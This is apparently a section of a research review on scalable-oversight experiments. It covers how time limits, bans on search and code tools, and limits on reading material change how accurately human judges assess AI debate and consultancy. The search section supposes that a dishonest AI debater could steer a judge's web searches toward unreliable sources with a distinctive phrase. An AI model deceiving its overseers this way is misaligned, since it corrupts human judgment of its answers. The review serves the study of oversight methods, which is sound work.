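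The AI assistant saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, or 25.9 percent, so unaided students took about 49 seconds. With seven requirements per case, students needed roughly 5.8 minutes without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it. Neither group came close to ten minutes on average, but a four-minute limit would have cut into the unaided students' work much more than the assisted students'. Worledge and colleagues expect that a shorter limit might make the assistant look better at helping people catch defects but worse at saving time. If everyone used all the time available, the measured time saving would disappear.

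*HoT* also set a maximum of 20 minutes for ten questions and forbade scratch paper and outside resources. It reports that some people answered most questions properly and then chose at random near the end to finish quickly. An average over the whole session would mix careful judgments with guesses, so experimenters who use such a limit should check whether accuracy falls on the last few questions.

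Other recent studies have focused more on screening out judges who go too fast. In their experiment on questioning a language model about law, medicine and Lojban, Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question. The median participant took about seven. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge debates about COVID-19 and discarded sessions with abnormally short completion times. Their judges spent about 11 minutes on each debate.

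Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, went further by slowing judges down. Participants judged a debate about who was guilty in a detective story and had to spend a minimum time on each turn before they could see the next. They received $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes and 50 cents more for naming the real culprit. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded 31 who failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute.

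The Recchia and Liu studies did not need a short time limit to create a capability gap, because Recchia's participants lacked specialist knowledge and Liu's never saw the full detective story. Rushing the judges would only have added noise. In the QuALITY speed test, by contrast, Pang and colleagues told people to skim, so reading faster than 400 words a minute was part of the task.

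## What more time does for human accuracy

Choosing a time limit would be easier if researchers knew how accuracy changes with the limit, but there is little evidence on this. The most direct test is a set of pilots for one experiment, which tried limits of one to two minutes. The other evidence comes from comparisons between studies that differ in much more than the limit, and from data on paid reviewers whose employer changed their hours.

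### Pilots at 60, 90 and 120 seconds

Before settling on 90 seconds for their single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried other time limits on a separate pool of 55 crowdworkers. Depending on the task, these judges saw a QuALITY story alone, the story with quotations picked out, or the story with quotations and an argument for each answer. They had 60 seconds in the first round, and several said this was too short to read the arguments. The researchers therefore allowed 90 seconds on half of the questions in the second round, then 90 seconds on one half and 120 on the other in the third.

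Longer time limits hardly changed accuracy, and the paper describes the small differences in two ways. The main text reports that people were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. The appendix reports a very small gain from 60 to 90 seconds, and that the gains from longer limits were largest for judges who saw only the story. Both could be right if the gain from 60 to 90 seconds was larger than the later drop, or if the story-only judges kept improving while the others got slightly worse.

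The time limits also rose from round to round, as judges gained practice and writers learned which of their arguments had persuaded people. Comparisons within a round are therefore the fairest, but no round included both 60 and 120 seconds. In the main experiment, workers improved by about 4 percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, which is enough to hide a small effect of time or be mistaken for one.

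A longer limit can help only the judges who would use the extra time. In the main experiment, judges had 90 seconds, and the median time used ranged from 54 to 69 seconds across groups. It was longest for judges who saw only the story, which fits the appendix's report that they gained most from a longer limit.

Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate than faster ones. But this compares different people, and if slow readers need more time to get as far as fast ones, extra time could help every worker without producing a correlation between time and accuracy across the group. Parrish and colleagues also considered whether 120 seconds was still so short that people rushed as much as they did with 60. They thought this less likely, because they would then have expected the effect to vary more from worker to worker.

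### Correcting for guessing

Other studies gave people QuALITY questions under different limits, but some offered two answer options and others four. A judge who knows nothing will score about 50 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. To put the scores on one scale, suppose that a judge knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × chance

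k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A raw score of 70 percent then becomes 40 percent with two options and 60 percent with four. The table applies this correction to Pang and colleagues' 45-second test, the 90-second single-turn experiment, the five-minute experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the five-minute two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues' untimed readers.

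| Time allowed | Options | What judges saw | Raw accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 4 | Story | 48.2% | 31% |
| 90 seconds | 2 | Story | 62.5–70.2% | 25–40% |
| 90 seconds | 2 | Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% | 45–48% |
| 5 minutes | 4 | Story | 48.6% | 31% |
| 5 minutes | 2 | Story and quotations | 74.8%, with 8.0% abstaining | 58% |
| No limit | 4 | Story | 93.5% | 91% |

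The ranges at 90 seconds reflect the different ways the researchers picked the wrong answer for each question. The 58 percent figure counts every abstention as a coin flip.

Comparisons between the shorter and longer time limits are unreliable because the judges were different people. Judges who saw only the story did no better with five minutes than with 45 seconds, while judges who also had quotations did better with five minutes than with 90 seconds. Pang and colleagues used practiced crowdworkers who had passed a reading test, whereas Bowman and colleagues counted only four people, who could not earn a bonus. The judges in the two-turn experiment were the better half of a pilot group, which might explain their whole advantage.

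The clocks differed too, because only Bowman and colleagues counted the time people spent reading the question.

The correction is imperfect because people rarely guess evenly. In the two-option experiments, the researchers chose wrong answers that had tempted earlier readers, so a guessing judge might score below 50 percent. With four options, a guesser can often rule one out and score above 25 percent. The best language model that Pang and colleagues tested without the text had a corrected score of 24 percent, only 7 points below the people who had 45 seconds with the story.

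Accuracy also varied widely under the same time limit. Pang and colleagues' annotators had 45 seconds in every round, yet their corrected score rose from 19 percent in the first round to 45 percent in the last. The fast reader whom Bowman and colleagues excluded had a corrected score of 85 percent, against an average of 31 percent for the other four. With differences this large between rounds and people, these studies cannot show whether accuracy rises, falls or stays level between 45 seconds and five minutes.

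The gap between these limits and untimed reading is more robust. The untimed score of 93.5 percent is a majority vote of three readers, which inflates it. If the three made mistakes independently, each would have needed an accuracy of about 84 percent to produce that score, and 84 percent becomes 79 after the correction. They probably tended to miss the same questions, in which case their individual accuracy was higher still. Even 79 percent is far above every average for people who had only the story and a time limit.

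However, the untimed readers may not have spent more time per question. Pang and colleagues had people check the questions without a time limit. Each person read a story and then answered 20 questions about it, in an estimated 50 to 60 minutes. That is at most three minutes per question, including the time to rate how clear each one was. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes per question, but their participants usually got a new story each time and could not finish it. The untimed readers could use one careful reading to answer all 20 questions.

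### The speed-accuracy curve

Psychologists have studied the effect of time more precisely in much quicker tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is acceptable. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes a common method. Participants hold back their answer until they hear a tone, then respond within about 300 milliseconds. By varying the wait before the tone, researchers can plot accuracy against time, and they often describe the result with an equation from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren:

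A(t) = L × (1 − exp(−r(t − d))) when t is greater than d, and 0 before that

Here A(t) is accuracy above chance after time t. The delay, d, is the time before a person has any useful information and can do better than guess. The rate, r, sets how quickly accuracy rises after that. L is the final level, which more time will not raise. According to *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a person reaches about 63 percent of the final level at time d + 1/r. By d + 3/r they have reached 95 percent.

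In these experiments A is usually a score called d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often people say yes when they should with how often they say yes when they should not. Someone who says yes to everything scores zero. A judge who knows nothing also gets zero on the score corrected for guessing, so that score can stand in for A in a rough calculation. But the time scales are very different. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fitted a similar curve to decisions made in 0.7 to 4.2 seconds, and a person searching a 5,000-word story makes many such decisions.

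With that caution, the curve helps to interpret the pilots. Suppose that a judge's corrected accuracy starts to rise after 10 seconds, passes 36 percent at 90 seconds (the middle of the range for the story-only judges) and heads toward the untimed 91 percent. The rate would then have to be about 0.0063 per second, which gives these scores:

| Time | Corrected accuracy | Raw accuracy with two options |
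|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 25% | 62% |
| 90 seconds | 36% | 68% |
| 120 seconds | 45% | 73% |
| 5 minutes | 76% | 88% |

A single smooth curve rising toward the untimed score fits the data badly. On such a curve, going from 60 to 120 seconds would add more than 10 points of raw accuracy, but the pilots found almost no change. The corrected score at five minutes would be 76 percent, but Bowman and colleagues' participants averaged 31 percent.

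A model with two ways of working, searching for keywords and reading the whole story, would fit better. Searching can help quickly and then stop helping. Suppose that searching alone can never take a judge past 36 percent accuracy, corrected for guessing, that it begins to help after 10 seconds, and that 1/r is 15 seconds. Raw accuracy with two options would then be 67.4 percent at 60 seconds and 68.0 percent at 120, and a small pilot could not detect the difference. Reading the whole story would follow a second curve, with a delay of many minutes and a much higher final level. Overall accuracy would rise, flatten out and rise again, and all three pilot limits could fall on the flat part. Accuracy could therefore stay level between one and two minutes and still be much higher at twenty. These parameters are only illustrative, because three limits with tiny differences in accuracy are too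 few to estimate a curve.

People also choose how to work based on how much time they expect to have. A judge with 90 seconds will probably start searching at once, while a judge with half an hour may start reading at the first page and know less after 90 seconds than the hurried judge does. Accuracy may therefore follow a different curve over time for each announced limit. Psychologists can avoid this problem by unpredictably varying when the tone sounds in each trial, so participants cannot plan around it.

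*Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* lists deadlines, instructions and payoffs as ways to make people work faster or slower, but notes that a response signal controls how long they actually take. A deadline only sets a maximum, so when Parrish and colleagues raised theirs from 90 to 120 seconds, many judges may still have taken about a minute.

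Some psychologists instead explain the trade-off as a mixture of quick guesses and slower, considered answers. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* notes that this theory predicts a straight line between speed and accuracy, which holds over part of the range at best. The theory is still useful for interpreting an average score. A corrected score of 31 percent could mean that every judge did slightly better than guessing on every question, or that judges found the right passage on about a third of the questions and guessed on the rest. More time would help differently in each case. Averaging over people can also distort the curve, so *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism* fits a separate curve to each participant before looking for a common pattern. Estimating separately how fast accuracy rises and where it levels off is also a way to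 tell a hurried judge from a less able one.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Much stronger evidence that time limits affect skilled reviewers comes from the US Patent Office. Examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, mostly by searching earlier patents and publications, known as prior art. They average 19 hours per application. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot find and explain a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

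In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) made use of the patent office's unusual pay scale, in which each promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets per application by 10 to 15 percent. Between grades 7 and 14, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 for artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and from 19.7 to 10.2 for compound tools, one of the simplest. The hours are a quota that examiners can average over their caseload, so the limit is softer than a countdown on a screen.

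The researchers analyzed about 1.2 million applications and 9,000 examiners, and compared each examiner's decisions at different grades. This removes fixed differences between people, such as a lenient temperament. Supervisors assign applications within each technical group roughly at random, so examiners should not get stronger applications after a promotion.

Grant rates rose with every promotion. Examiners granted 18.6 percentage points more of their applications at grade 14 than they had at grade 7. The office granted 68 percent overall. When Frakes and Wasserman accounted separately for years of experience, the rise was 10.3 points. They also related grants directly to hours and estimated that doubling everyone's time would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 points.

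The grant rate jumped when examiners were promoted to grade 14, then fell by more than 5 points over the following years as they gained experience. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build a case for rejection within the hours they have, and that each promotion sets them back by cutting those hours.

The examiners seem to have saved time on the slowest part of the job. To reject an invention as obvious, they often have to combine several earlier sources, which takes longer than finding one that already describes it. At grade 14, the share of their rejections based on obviousness was about 5 percentage points lower. The share of cited prior art that the examiners had found themselves, a rough measure of how much they searched, also fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

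Patents have no answer key, so Frakes and Wasserman used the European and Japanese patent offices as a benchmark. Both apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Of the US patents whose inventors had also applied to both offices, 44 percent were approved by both. That figure was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by examiners at grade 14 than for those granted at grade 7. Examiners granted more patents while average quality fell, so the additional patents must have been weaker than average. Some of them may still have been valid, since the foreign offices make mistakes too.

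Lighter supervision could explain part of the pattern. The last two promotions let examiners sign off on more of their own work, and they may have become less careful with fewer people checking it. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such authority, but supervisors may informally check less at those points too.

A later study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), helps avoid this problem. In 2010, the Patent Office gave every examiner two extra hours per application, whether or not they had been promoted. The study found that the quality of "secondary" drug patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes a drug, improved after this change. Promotions had the opposite effect, reducing by roughly 10 points the share of these patents that the European office also allowed.

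Promotions had no such effect on patents for active ingredients, whose chemical structure makes earlier work easier to search for. For secondary patents, the effect was larger when examiners could not have seen a European search report on the same invention. Time seems to have mattered most when the search was hard and no one else had done it. An AI assistant that searched reliably might reduce the harm a time limit does, although a judge who had to check the assistant's search would save less time.

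Examiners who were short of time erred mostly by granting patents they should have rejected. Applicants were no more likely to appeal a rejection from these examiners, according to a review in the online legal journal Jotwell. In oversight terms, less time raised the false positive rate. This is probably because the law presumes that an applicant deserves a patent unless the examiner shows otherwise. If examiners had to prove that an invention deserved a patent before granting one, a shortage of time would presumably lead to more wrongful rejections.

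Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, extends the patent findings to people who review AI output. Proper review is possible only if reviewers have enough hours to give every item the time it needs. If the hours needed grow by 30 percent a year, doubling the reviewers' hours delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito concludes that reviewers with too little time become more lenient and less reliable. The argument is theoretical, and the claim about leniency depends on what happens to work that nobody has finished checking. If nothing can go ahead without a reviewer's approval, overload might cause delays instead.

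### Judging AI output in a hurry

Recent studies of people judging AI-generated material mostly record how long participants chose to take, without imposing different time limits. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, the median judgment took 34 seconds. Participants were right about whether an item was true in 74.1 percent of the slower judgments and 67.3 percent of the faster ones. For whether AI had produced the item, the figures were 56.4 and 47.8 percent. The study reports these differences as exploratory, and they may arise because careful people take longer and judge better.

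Very fast answers may be little more than guesses. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared two texts and picked the one that seemed human-written. In the fastest quarter of responses, which took less than 10.6 seconds, they chose between the two groups of texts almost at random, while slower judges leaned toward one group.

But taking longer does not always help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw an AI system's prediction, in some cases with an explanation written to persuade them. The most persuasive explanations made people much slower without meaningfully changing their accuracy. People who saw explanations relied on the AI more, and much of that increase was in cases where the AI was wrong. If judges spend extra minutes reading a persuasive case for a wrong answer, a tighter time limit might not reduce their accuracy.

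To isolate the effect of time, experimenters have to set it themselves, because people who choose to take longer may differ in other ways. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) calls for studies of people working with AI to control time in this way. It varies both the time available and when participants can start using a language model. It cites earlier research in which people who spent little time on a writing task were more influenced by an opinionated AI assistant. It also warns that the benefits of working alone before turning to AI may shrink under time pressure.

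People in a hurry may stop checking work before they stop producing it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) followed three teams using AI tools against a deadline, and two of them independently reported that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". Copying material between tools also took time they could have spent evaluating it. About half an hour in, one team decided to design its experiment without AI because it could not have recovered from a mistake at that stage. Three teams are too few to show that the deadline caused the lack of checking. The study proposes a test that would vary how much time teams have and measure the share of AI outputs each team evaluates as a group.

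## Taking away search, calculators and code execution

Judges with plenty of time can still fail to check an answer if they lack the tools. A ban on search, calculators or code execution removes one way of checking, so how much it weakens judges depends on the question.

### What each tool does for a judge

Search gives a judge facts, and a calculator prevents arithmetic slips. If a judge working on paper gets each of ten calculations right 98 percent of the time, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. With a calculator the chance is close to zero, though the judge can still set up the wrong calculation. Running code lets a judge test a program instead of working out what it would do by reading it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI judges that use tools, makes a similar distinction between adding knowledge, exposing evidence for inspection and testing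 whether an answer works.

Suppose an AI system writes a function to sort a list of numbers. The function takes the first number, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger numbers after it, then does the same within each group. Any other number equal to the first belongs to neither group, so the function drops it. It correctly turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

A judge who can only read the code has to think of repeated numbers and work out what happens to them. If they trace an example by hand and pick 3, 1, 2, they will become more confident in a faulty function. A judge who can run the code needs less insight, because they can enter ten random digits and see whether ten come back. The function passes only if all ten are different, which happens about 4 times in 10,000.

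But running code helps only if the tests are good. If the judge used lists of three random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, only about 0.3 percent of the lists would contain a repeat, and 100 such tests would miss the mistake about three-quarters of the time. A calculator would be useless to this judge. Search would help somewhat, because the judge could find a correct sorting function and compare the two, but they would still have to read code.

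Banning code execution would therefore create a large capability gap here, while banning calculators would create none. For a question about a treaty's date, only a ban on search would matter.

### Non-experts with the whole web

Some questions are hard even for people who are allowed to search the web. Rein and colleagues (2023) designed *GPQA*, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to be difficult to answer with a search engine. Skilled non-experts scored about 34 percent, despite having open web access and spending over 30 minutes per question on average. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the question's field scored 65 percent.

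If we correct for guessing among four options, the non-experts knew about 12 percent of the answers and the experts about 53 percent. A ban on search therefore isn't needed to create a gap on these questions. The gap in raw scores is already 31 points, and a ban could lower the non-experts' score by at most about 9 points, to the 25 percent expected from guessing. In the 2022 experiment on MMLU, by contrast, participants could probably have found many of the answers online.

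Rein and colleagues had no comparison group without search, so GPQA does not show that search is useless to a judge. Their non-experts also had to find each answer from scratch, whereas a judge who has read a debate has specific claims to look up and can ask both debaters what to search for. Search might therefore help assisted judges more than unaided ones. If so, banning it would lower the assisted score more than the unaided score and make the oversight method look worse than it is.

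Chatbots are a bigger problem for such an experiment than search engines. They now answer questions like these better than the experts did, so a judge who consulted one would no longer be a useful stand-in for someone who cannot work out the answer.

### How searching can mislead

People who search online to check a claim can end up believing a falsehood. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans rated popular news articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict was the answer key.

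In the first experiment, 3,006 people saw three articles each within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before rating the articles. This group was 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, a relative increase of 19 percent. The other group could also search, so the effect of searching may be larger than this difference.

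In the next three experiments, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. In the second, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. The third experiment used the same articles three to six months later, when there had been time for fact-checks to appear, and the fourth used articles about COVID-19. In the fifth, a new group had to search with Google, and a browser extension recorded the results they saw.

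Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. The last column of the table subtracts the rise in belief in false articles from the rise in belief in true ones, so a positive number means searching helped people tell the two apart.

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1.5 |
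| 2. Before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. Before and after, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Before and after, COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, Google required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the two experiments with separate groups, searching made people more willing to believe articles in general, but there was little sign that it made them worse at telling true articles from false ones. In the other three, belief in false articles rose more. Those experiments had no group that reconsidered the articles without searching, so reconsidering may account for some of the change.

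The false positive rate rose every time, which is the important result for oversight. Overall accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers could fail to show this, because better verdicts on the right answers would offset worse verdicts on the wrong ones.

Aslett and colleagues suspect that people were encountering "data voids", topics on which a search engine can find little reliable material. In the fifth experiment, belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not control which results people saw, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

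Searches for a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable source 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches with that phrase returned an unreliable source 63 percent of the time, while searches with "famine" but not "engineered" never did.

A dishonest AI debater could exploit a judge's access to search by using a distinctive phrase that leads to bad sources when the judge looks it up. The danger is greatest for recent or obscure claims. It is lower for an exam question about contract law, because many reliable pages probably exist and no one has much reason to flood the results with false ones.

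### The same AI judge with and without tools

Few studies have compared people judging AI answers with and without a tool, but some have made this comparison for AI judges. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) gave language models web search and code execution to help them choose the better of two responses. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) had small models decide whether an answer to a factual question was correct, first from memory and then with three web search results. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models that could run Python code with models that could not.

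The table shows some of their results. A judge that guessed would score about 50 percent on each task.

| Study | Judge | What it judged | Tool | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | GPT-4o, short prompt | Long factual answers | Search | 63% | 81% |
| Findeis and colleagues | GPT-4o, long prompt | Long factual answers | Search | 78% | 80% |
| Findeis and colleagues | GPT-4o, long prompt | Competition programming | Code | 38% | 72% |
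| Badshah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | A small model's answers on PopQA | Search | 44% | 88% |
| Badshah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | A larger model's answers on PopQA | Search | 61% | 77% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Code | 80.2% | 85.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPQA | Code | 57.3% | 56.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPQA | Code | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Following precise instructions | Code | 75.0% | 84.0% |

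In the first two rows, how much GPT-4o lost without search depended heavily on the prompt. Findeis and colleagues had inserted factual errors into one answer in each pair. When the short prompt asked only which answer was better, search raised GPT-4o's score by 18 points. The long prompt asked it to write its own answer first, which raised its score by 15 points even without search, and search then added only 2 more.

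On competition programming, the judges without tools did worse than chance. Each pair contained a correct solution and a faulty one by GPT-4, and the judges tended to choose GPT-4's, perhaps because they preferred its style. Running the code largely overcame this tendency. But on simple programming problems, where GPT-4-style judges already scored above 97 percent, running code lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

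Findeis and colleagues also built a tool for checking arithmetic, the closest any of these tests came to giving a judge a calculator. On 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with the tool scored only around 56 percent, and GPT-4o with the long prompt did better without it. One likely reason is that a solution can have no arithmetic errors and still answer the wrong question. The tool did help on another set of mathematics problems, so the evidence on calculators is mixed.

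In experiments by Badshah and colleagues, search made all four judges more accurate on all four question sets. The gains were largest on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure people and things. Averaged over all judges and question sets, search added about 18 points when the answers came from a model with 8 billion parameters, but only about 8 when they came from one with 70 billion. The larger model's mistakes may have been more plausible and harder to refute with three short search results. If the pattern continues, search will help judges less as the systems they oversee improve.

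A judge also has to know how to use a tool. Xu and colleagues found that giving the Qwen judges a way to run code either changed their average accuracy by less than a point or lowered it. On a harder test of following instructions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 61.3 to 52.5 percent. After the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the same model to judge with code, its average over five subjects rose from 65.7 to 75.7 percent. Part of this gain came from practice at judging, but a version trained on the same data without code did worse on reasoning and following instructions than the version trained with it.

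One of their examples shows how running code can help a judge. Two letters each had to be entirely in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. The trained judge counted with code and found 58 in the first letter and 60 in the second, which also contained lowercase text. It correctly chose the first. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second on the grounds that 20 was more than 23.

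Running code helps a judge less when it already reads code well. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) took 32 programs that simulate heat, waves or fluids and made a faulty copy of each, for example by flipping a plus or minus sign. The copies still ran but produced physically impossible behavior. AI judges first assessed the programs by reading them, then could take up to six actions, such as running a modified version, before revising their verdicts. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, using extended reasoning, was already right 93 percent of the time from reading alone and gained 1.9 points.

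A judge can see a program fail without knowing why. Even with extended reasoning, when Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation missed every real defect 31 percent of the time. Seeing the failure may be enough for a yes-or-no verdict, but a judge who has to say what needs fixing would need to understand the cause. Without extended reasoning, the same model was also easily misled by false comments in the code. After running the programs, it accepted only 25 percent of the valid ones.

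Search results can mislead AI judges too. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a model checked claims about US Supreme Court decisions with and without web search. With search, it got 57.4 percent of the verdicts right, slightly fewer than without. It was also worse at naming the supporting cases, partly because the scoring penalized any case outside a fixed list. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), when a judge received a plausible but wrong document alongside an answer, its false alarms on error-free answers rose by more than two-thirds. Giving the judge the answer's source material helped it catch many more real errors.

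These studies test AI judges working alone. No sandwiching study seems to have given judges a tool in one condition and withheld it in another, so it is unknown how much of a measured gap comes from banning tools. The closest is a calculator experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, which used 100 grade-school mathematics problems. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku as debaters with and without a calculator, but never gave the judge one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the judges also had no access in any condition to the sources behind the debaters' arguments.

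### Keeping judges away from forbidden tools

Experimenters can keep a tool from an AI judge by not connecting it. A human judge working from home has a browser and a phone, so experimenters can do little more than ask them not to use either and look for signs that they did.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often people use AI when given no instructions about it. In July and August 2025 they paid people $1.25 to complete a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, who pasted text at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 83.7 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

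Even the lower rate would affect an experiment. Suppose that judges without help score 50 percent, and that the ones who secretly consult a chatbot score 90. If 8 percent of judges did so, the measured floor would be:

0.92 × 50 + 0.08 × 90 = 53.2 percent

With a ceiling of 90 percent and an assisted accuracy of 70 percent, the share of the gap recovered would fall from 50 percent to about 46 percent. At the Mechanical Turk rate, the floor would rise to about 83 percent, leaving almost no gap to study.

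Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin had another 50 people on Prolific agree to answer without it, and flagged none of them. With so few participants, however, the drop from 8 percent could be chance, and the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

Blocking copy and paste worked less well. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants may still have used AI. They also found that 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Keystroke records were missing for 13.7 percent, which suggests that these participants had disabled or altered the software that blocked pasting.

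These methods work better for surveys with written answers than for oversight experiments. A judge can copy a question into a chatbot and click the option it recommends without pasting anything back, so the copy-and-paste rules would miss this. A judge who photographs the screen with a phone leaves no trace in the browser. Software can record when a participant leaves the page, but people do that for many innocent reasons, and Xu and Malkin found that this measure both missed suspected AI users and flagged many other participants.

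Excluding people who finish too quickly would not catch the suspected AI users either. They took a median of about ten minutes to complete the survey, compared with about six for everyone else, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Some AI systems can now fill in a survey by operating a browser. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three of them on the version of the survey that asked people not to use AI, giving each 30 attempts. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini refused every time. Perplexity's agent completed the survey seven times, but each time it selected an option saying it could not guarantee it would avoid AI. A question about AI use may catch some of these systems, unless people instruct them to lie.

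AI use can also distort expert ratings, making the expert benchmark unreliable as well as the restricted judges' baseline. In *BriefMe* (2025), a study of AI help with legal briefs, the researchers suspected that some human raters had used AI, because the raters' explanations were generic or irrelevant. They had planned to test an AI judge by its agreement with these raters, but switched to scoring the quality of each rating.

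For stricter control, Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, and they would like recruitment sites to offer the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams. Neither would reveal a judge using a phone, so experiments that depend on a strict ban may need to bring judges into a supervised room. In an in-person pilot with 88 students, Xu and Malkin did not see habits that were common online, such as browsing other websites partway through.

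## Limiting what judges can read, and how the verdict on debate changed

Experimenters can limit what judges read as well as their tools, and this choice seems to have changed the conclusion about whether debate helps. Four experiments with human judges used QuALITY stories. Two let judges open the story for a few minutes, and arguments for each answer did not help them. The other two showed judges only the passages that debaters quoted, and judges did much better with debate.

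### Judges with the story and a clock

For the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge in an early group chose their correct answer and 50 cents each time one chose their incorrect answer, because wrong answers are harder to defend. For a question about what showed a space pilot's humility, the writer with the correct answer quoted his surprise when a woman in a bar recognized him. The writer with the wrong answer quoted his lack of interest in a gold watch he received. Both quoted the story accurately, so the judges had to decide which passage answered the question.

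In the main experiment, 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds per question. They rotated through three versions of the task, seeing the story alone, the story with each side's quotations, or the story with quotations and arguments. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story.

Quotations raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on how the researchers picked the wrong answer. Adding the arguments then lowered it by about 2 to 5 points, to between 67.7 and 71.7 percent. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

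A survey of 91 of the workers fits this result. Those who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no such difference. Twenty-one people had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading.

The arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other, so a false claim could go unchallenged. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues had new writers rebut each argument. Judges decided once before the rebuttals and once after, with five minutes each time. They always had the story and quotations, but saw the arguments on only some questions.

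Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time without arguments. With arguments, they were right 72.8 percent of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2 percent after. These differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers paid judges more to abstain if unsure, judges were right on about 82 percent of the questions they chose to answer at the first judgment, with or without arguments.

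Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. The researchers gave a sample of the arguments and rebuttals an average rating above 7 out of 10, and judged that at least 85 percent of the rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to answer. But they were grading material from their own experiment, and their scale measured whether a writer could have made a better case, not whether it would help a judge.

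### Judges who see only quotations

Michael and colleagues hid the stories completely from judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Software highlighted the quotations so judges knew they were genuine. In pilots, debaters did not always use up longer limits, and shorter ones sometimes made it hard to build a coherent argument. Consultants had twice the character limit, so judges could receive the same amount of text per round in both formats.

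Judges chose the correct answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers accounted for differences between judges.

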